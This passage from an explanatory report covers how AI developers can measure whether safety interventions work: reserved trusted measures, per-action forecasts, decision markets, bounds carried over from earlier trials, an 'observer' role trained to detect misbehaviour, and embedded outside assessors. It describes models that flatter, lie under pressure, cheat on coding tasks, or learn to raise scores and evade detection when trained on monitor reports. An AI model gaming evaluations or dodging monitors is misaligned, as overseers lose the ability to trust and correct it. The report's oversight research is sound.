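Evidence from a holdout is only as reliable as the measure of failure it uses. If the same automated evaluator grades the held-out runs and supplies the reward in training, the trained model may learn to score higher without doing better work. A developer can guard against this by reserving a trusted measure, such as a set of expert-graded tasks, and never using it to train a model, tune a classifier or choose between versions.

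When a developer uses a measure to choose between versions of a system, the winner's score tends to overstate its quality, even if no model trains on the measure. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, and experts would approve 70% of the answers from each. Testing a version on 400 answers gives a standard error of 2.3 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 results will average about 74%, with the extra 4 points due to luck. If experts graded 400 new answers from the winning version, they would approve 70% on average.

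Significance tests have a similar problem. If each of the 20 versions has a 5% chance of passing a test for improvement by luck, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

A developer can slow this down by using the measure only once per release and replacing its tasks regularly. Showing the development team only a pass or fail also reveals less than showing them a score, but a team that sees enough results can still learn what it takes to pass. The main demand is on experts' time, since each fresh check in this example needs 400 verdicts.

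A check stays informative longer if developers discard the models that fail it than if they train against it. Suppose 20 of 100 training runs produce a model with a serious flaw, and a reserved audit catches 18 of those without wrongly flagging any good models. If the developer discards the 18, two of the remaining 82 models are flawed, or 2.4%. Rerunning the audit wouldn't find those two if it always gives the same verdict on the same model. If the developer instead trains on the audit's verdicts, the audit's 90% detection rate may fall, and measuring the drop would require another check.

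### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecast can be impossible to get right if people act on it, as in the earlier example of a system whose interruptions prevented every failure. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls this the prophet's dilemma and gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Officials order social distancing only if a forecast puts the chance of many infections above 50%. Infections are few with distancing and many without it, so every forecast is wrong.

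The forecaster can escape it by making one forecast for each action: many infections without distancing, and few with it. Both can be correct whatever the officials decide. This works if

$$P(Y\mid A,\ \text{forecast } F \text{ issued}) = P(Y\mid A)$$

which means that once we know the action A, the forecast has no further influence on the outcome Y. Boeken and colleagues call this forecast-invariance. It holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. They prove that without such a structure, there is no general guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

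A warning to an agent could break this condition if it includes the critic's score, because the agent may react differently to "90% risk" than to "65% risk". The developer would then have to treat the two warnings as separate actions and forecast the outcome of each.

Forecasts for each action are useful for decisions because the difference between them is the intervention's predicted effect. But each case can test only the forecast for the action taken, which can reward false forecasts. An example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work also applies to agents. Suppose 50% of runs succeed if the system interrupts them and 25% succeed if it doesn't, and the system chooses whichever action has the higher forecast success rate.

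| Predictor | Forecast if interrupted | Forecast if left alone | What the system does | Mean squared error | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 25% | Interrupts | 0.25 | 50% |
| Wrong about interrupting | 20% | 25% | Leaves runs alone | 0.19 | 25% |

The second predictor has the lower error because failure is easier to predict when it is more common, and no outcome contradicts its forecast of 20%. A developer who compared their accuracy in live use would choose the predictor that halves the success rate. This can happen even if no one intends to deceive the developer.

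### What decision markets require

The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. People bet on the result of each possible action, the decision-maker uses the odds to choose one, and bets on the other actions become void.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire one of two software developers, A or B. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the chances are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the market's figure for B was already correct. If the expert instead pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert earns a reward for correcting A's figure.

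Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make honesty the single best choice for every expert if and only if every action has some chance of being taken. To see why the chance is necessary, suppose the manager will never hire A. Two experts who disagree only about A would expect the same payment as each other for any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report.

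When every action is possible, the decision-maker can divide the usual accuracy score s by the probability d of the action taken. An expert's expected payment is then

$$\sum_a d_a\cdot\frac{s_a}{d_a}=\sum_a s_a$$

The probabilities cancel out, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the decision. The proof assumes that experts care only about their expected payment and think about one prediction at a time.

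A 2% holdout can do the same for a predictor. Suppose the system takes the action with the worse forecast in a random 2% of runs. The developer multiplies the squared errors in those runs by 50 and the errors in the rest by about 1.02. The correct predictor in the table then has an expected total error of 0.44, and the wrong one has 0.53, so the developer chooses the correct one. Without the weights, the wrong predictor would still have the lower error, at 0.19 compared with 0.25. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary accuracy scores can reward wrong forecasts even when every action is possible.

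The rarer an action is, the more weight each case of it gets. If the system takes the action in only 0.1% of cases, each error in those cases counts 1,000 times, so a few cases can decide the comparison. In a market, the most the decision-maker might have to pay also grows without limit as the chance of taking the action approaches zero.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run a decision market by selling securities that pay one dollar divided by the probability of the chosen action. Traders don't need to know that probability when they trade, as long as they trust that every action could be chosen. An AI company that pays outside forecasters would need them to trust this too, so it might let someone independent check that its random draws take place.

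A decision-maker can avoid random actions by asking for less information. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) shows that a decision-maker can ask one expert to recommend an action and reward the expert according to the result. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), several people report at the same time without seeing each other's reports. Each is then unsure what the decision will be, and under certain conditions this uncertainty can replace the random choice of action. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other methods, such as scoring forecasts on something measured before the decision, or making forecasters compete so that one's gain is another's loss.

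Boeken and colleagues also propose estimating the gap between the forecast and the actual success rate, instead of the total error, which includes unavoidable randomness. Both predictors in the table would have an expected gap of zero, because each is right about the action the system takes. Using this gap removes the reward for the wrong forecast but doesn't penalise it. No payment rule can use outcomes to correct a forecast about an action that nobody takes.

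### Carrying a trial over to a new version

Developers update their predictors far more often than they can run full trials. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) show how data from an earlier randomised trial can put bounds on the effect of a version the trial didn't include. They consider a system that alerts doctors to patients who may soon develop a disease.

Where the new version gives the same output as a version in the trial, the trial's outcomes are informative. Outcomes under the new version may still differ, because doctors' trust in a system affects how they respond to its alerts. Liu and colleagues mention a widely used sepsis predictor that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Doctors who get that many unhelpful alerts may start to ignore even the correct ones.

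Chen and Oberst assume that, for a given patient and output, a better-performing system never leads to a worse outcome. They also assume that when a system raises no alert, doctors act as they would without it. If the new version raises alerts for a kind of patient that never got one in the trial, the bounds on those patients' survival rate run from 0% to 100%.

Their simulation has four equally common kinds of patient. One group in the trial had no alerts, another had a system that alerted doctors to kind B, and a third had a system that alerted them to kinds C and D. The table gives the survival rates that follow from the simulation's formulas:

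| Kind of patient | Chance of disease | Survival without an alert | Survival with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | Not in the trial |
| B | 70% | 40% | 94% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 84% |
| D | 50% | 20% | 74% |

Suppose the hospital is considering two new versions. The first alerts doctors to kinds A and B and predicts the disease with 62.5% accuracy. The second alerts them to B, C and D and is 47.5% accurate. Both are more accurate than the systems in the trial, so the trial's survival rates with alerts are lower limits for the same patients.

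For the first version, survival among patients of kind A could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. It is between 94% and 100% for B, and exactly 30% and 20% for C and D, who get no alerts. The average is therefore between

$$\frac{0+94+30+20}{4}=36\%\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{100+100+30+20}{4}=62.5\%$$

The same calculation for the second version gives a survival rate of about 70% to 82.5%. Even its lowest possible rate is higher than the first version's highest, so the hospital can choose the less accurate version without another trial. The true rates in the simulation are 71% for the second version and 48% for the first. Patients of kind A are easy to recognise as high-risk, and doctors already watch them closely, so alerts about them do little good.

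A developer can partly test the assumptions if the trial includes at least two systems that sometimes agree. If patients do worse with the more accurate system when both give the same alert, the assumption about performance is false. Passing this test doesn't prove that the assumption will hold for later versions. Chen and Oberst recommend including several systems with different outputs in the original trial, which allows such tests and leaves fewer combinations untried.

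Their assumption about performance is questionable when alerts can do harm, because greater trust in a system makes its mistakes more damaging. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by assuming that better performance improves outcomes when a prediction is right and worsens them when it is wrong. It also assumes "counterfactual correctness", meaning that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one would have in the same case.

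Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated decisions based on real bail data. They scored each outcome from 0 to 1, giving credit for appearance in court and subtracting a little for requiring bail.

| New system | Width of the 2025 bounds | Bounds from the 2026 method | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk score, lower alert threshold | 0.70 | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| New risk score | 0.36 | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.73 |
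| First alert system, with no earlier trial | 0.28 | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.70 |

The bounds for the lower threshold are wide because the new system raised alerts for 80% of defendants, compared with 28% in the trial. The last row uses only records from before any alerts, much like the log from a shadow run. Such a log can therefore be used to bound an intervention's effect if the extra assumptions are true.

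The 2026 method works best when someone can later establish the correct prediction for every case, and it requires that making the prediction doesn't change what was correct. A doctor may eventually learn every patient's true diagnosis, but an AI company usually can't learn whether an interrupted run would have failed. An expert could still judge whether a blocked request was for something dangerous.

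Neither method accounts for changes in people's behaviour since the trial. If attackers have found a new way to word their requests, the trial's outcomes may no longer apply, even to cases that look the same. A developer can use a small holdout to check whether the bounds still hold, and can use the bounds to help decide which new versions to test.

### Training a model to be easier to read

A developer can also change the trained model so that misbehaviour is easier to detect. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) adds an "observer" role to a language model. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant that talks to users, but answers questions about the assistant in the third person. For example, an overseer could ask the observer whether the assistant ran the code it claims to have run.

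The researchers trained the observer on Qwen3.6-27B. In some exercises, the observer saw a user's prompt and predicted something about the assistant's reply. In others, the assistant had a secret instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the resulting behaviour without seeing the instruction. The researchers took the correct answers from the assistant's behaviour or its secret instructions. They also used additional training to keep the assistant close to its original state.

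They then tested how well different methods detected behaviour such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. These are the average AUCs on five sets of tests that weren't part of the observer's training:

| Method | Original assistant | Assistant after observer training |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 | 0.899 |
| Another model reads the transcript | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Ask the assistant directly | 0.776 | 0.892 |

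Sharing the assistant's weights seems to have helped the observer. Two larger models trained on the same data but with different weights reached only 0.684 and 0.647. The observer also did better than an activation oracle, which averaged 0.796. Activation oracles translate a model's internal activity into text. They can answer many kinds of question, but they recover only what is in their input, and their answers are sometimes fabricated.

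The improvement from asking the assistant directly is perhaps more useful, because it suggests the training made the model itself easier to oversee. The researchers don't know why, but the assistant may have become better at describing itself, or its behaviour may have become more obvious. The gains were uneven, and most methods got worse at detecting cheating on code and some kinds of false claims.

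The tests covered only one model, which answered without written reasoning, and the set of coding tasks had only 40 examples. The tests didn't include models given hidden goals through further training, or stronger models whose actions are harder to monitor. When the observer reasoned before answering, its AUC was 0.823, about the same as that of a much larger model reading the transcript.

The paper advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to avoid detection. The experiment doesn't show what happens if a company interrupts or retrains the assistant because of a report. A developer would need a holdout or a trial to find out.

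### Outside assessors

All these designs depend on a company being willing to look for bad news and report it. In late 2026, Anthropic began giving some outside assessors more access to its internal work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six-person team equipment and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

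OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. Outside organisations tested GPT-5 for abilities such as deception, hacking and working alone on long tasks, in addition to OpenAI's own tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

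Companies had more control over some earlier reviews. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or remove any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But if companies can block reviews, the public may see only the favourable ones, much as a court sees outcomes only for the defendants it releases.

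METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) had better terms. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on what was missing. Readers can then tell when a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see. The terms also let METR disagree publicly with Anthropic on an important point. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

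Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that these arrangements are still too weak because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects to this comparison and quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. This is a serious objection to treating METR as a regulator, but METR can still provide useful evidence without the power to stop a release, as long as it keeps its access and its right to publish.

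Assessors' findings could also become targets. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and expected the company to revise the report afterwards. METR released both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes, and explained the differences so that readers could see what changed in response to criticism. A finding is useful if the company fixes the problem. But if the company only improves the wording of its report, or trains a model to pass the assessor's tests, the next review will look better without any reduction in risk.

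Assessors can make it harder for a company to prepare for the exact test questions by publishing their methods while keeping some test cases secret. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Assessors can keep a test repeatable by using the same method with new cases. They could also hold the reserved measure themselves, count how often the company uses it, and check that holdouts are random.

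The table sets the designs against the failures each one addresses:

| Design | Failure it addresses | Main cost | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | Confusing risk with effect, effects that fade, missing labels | Some preventable failures | Deterrence, effects on very rare disasters |
| Randomising near the threshold | A badly placed threshold | Similar cases get different treatment | Effects at high scores |
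| Shadow running | Records distorted by earlier interventions | A delay in protection | The intervention's effect, how people will adapt |
| Reserved trusted measure | Scores that rise without real improvement | Expert time | Reliable results after too many uses |
| Forecasts for each action | Forecasts that change their own outcomes | Random actions and noisy weights | Whether forecasts for untried actions are right |
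| Bounds from an earlier trial | Evidence that covers only an old version | The original trial | Effects of later adaptation |
| Training a model to be easier to read | Misbehaviour that is hard to see in transcripts | Extra training, possible changes in the model | Whether acting on a report helps |
| Embedded assessors | Companies judging their own evidence | Sharing sensitive information | Evidence that the company withholds or removes |
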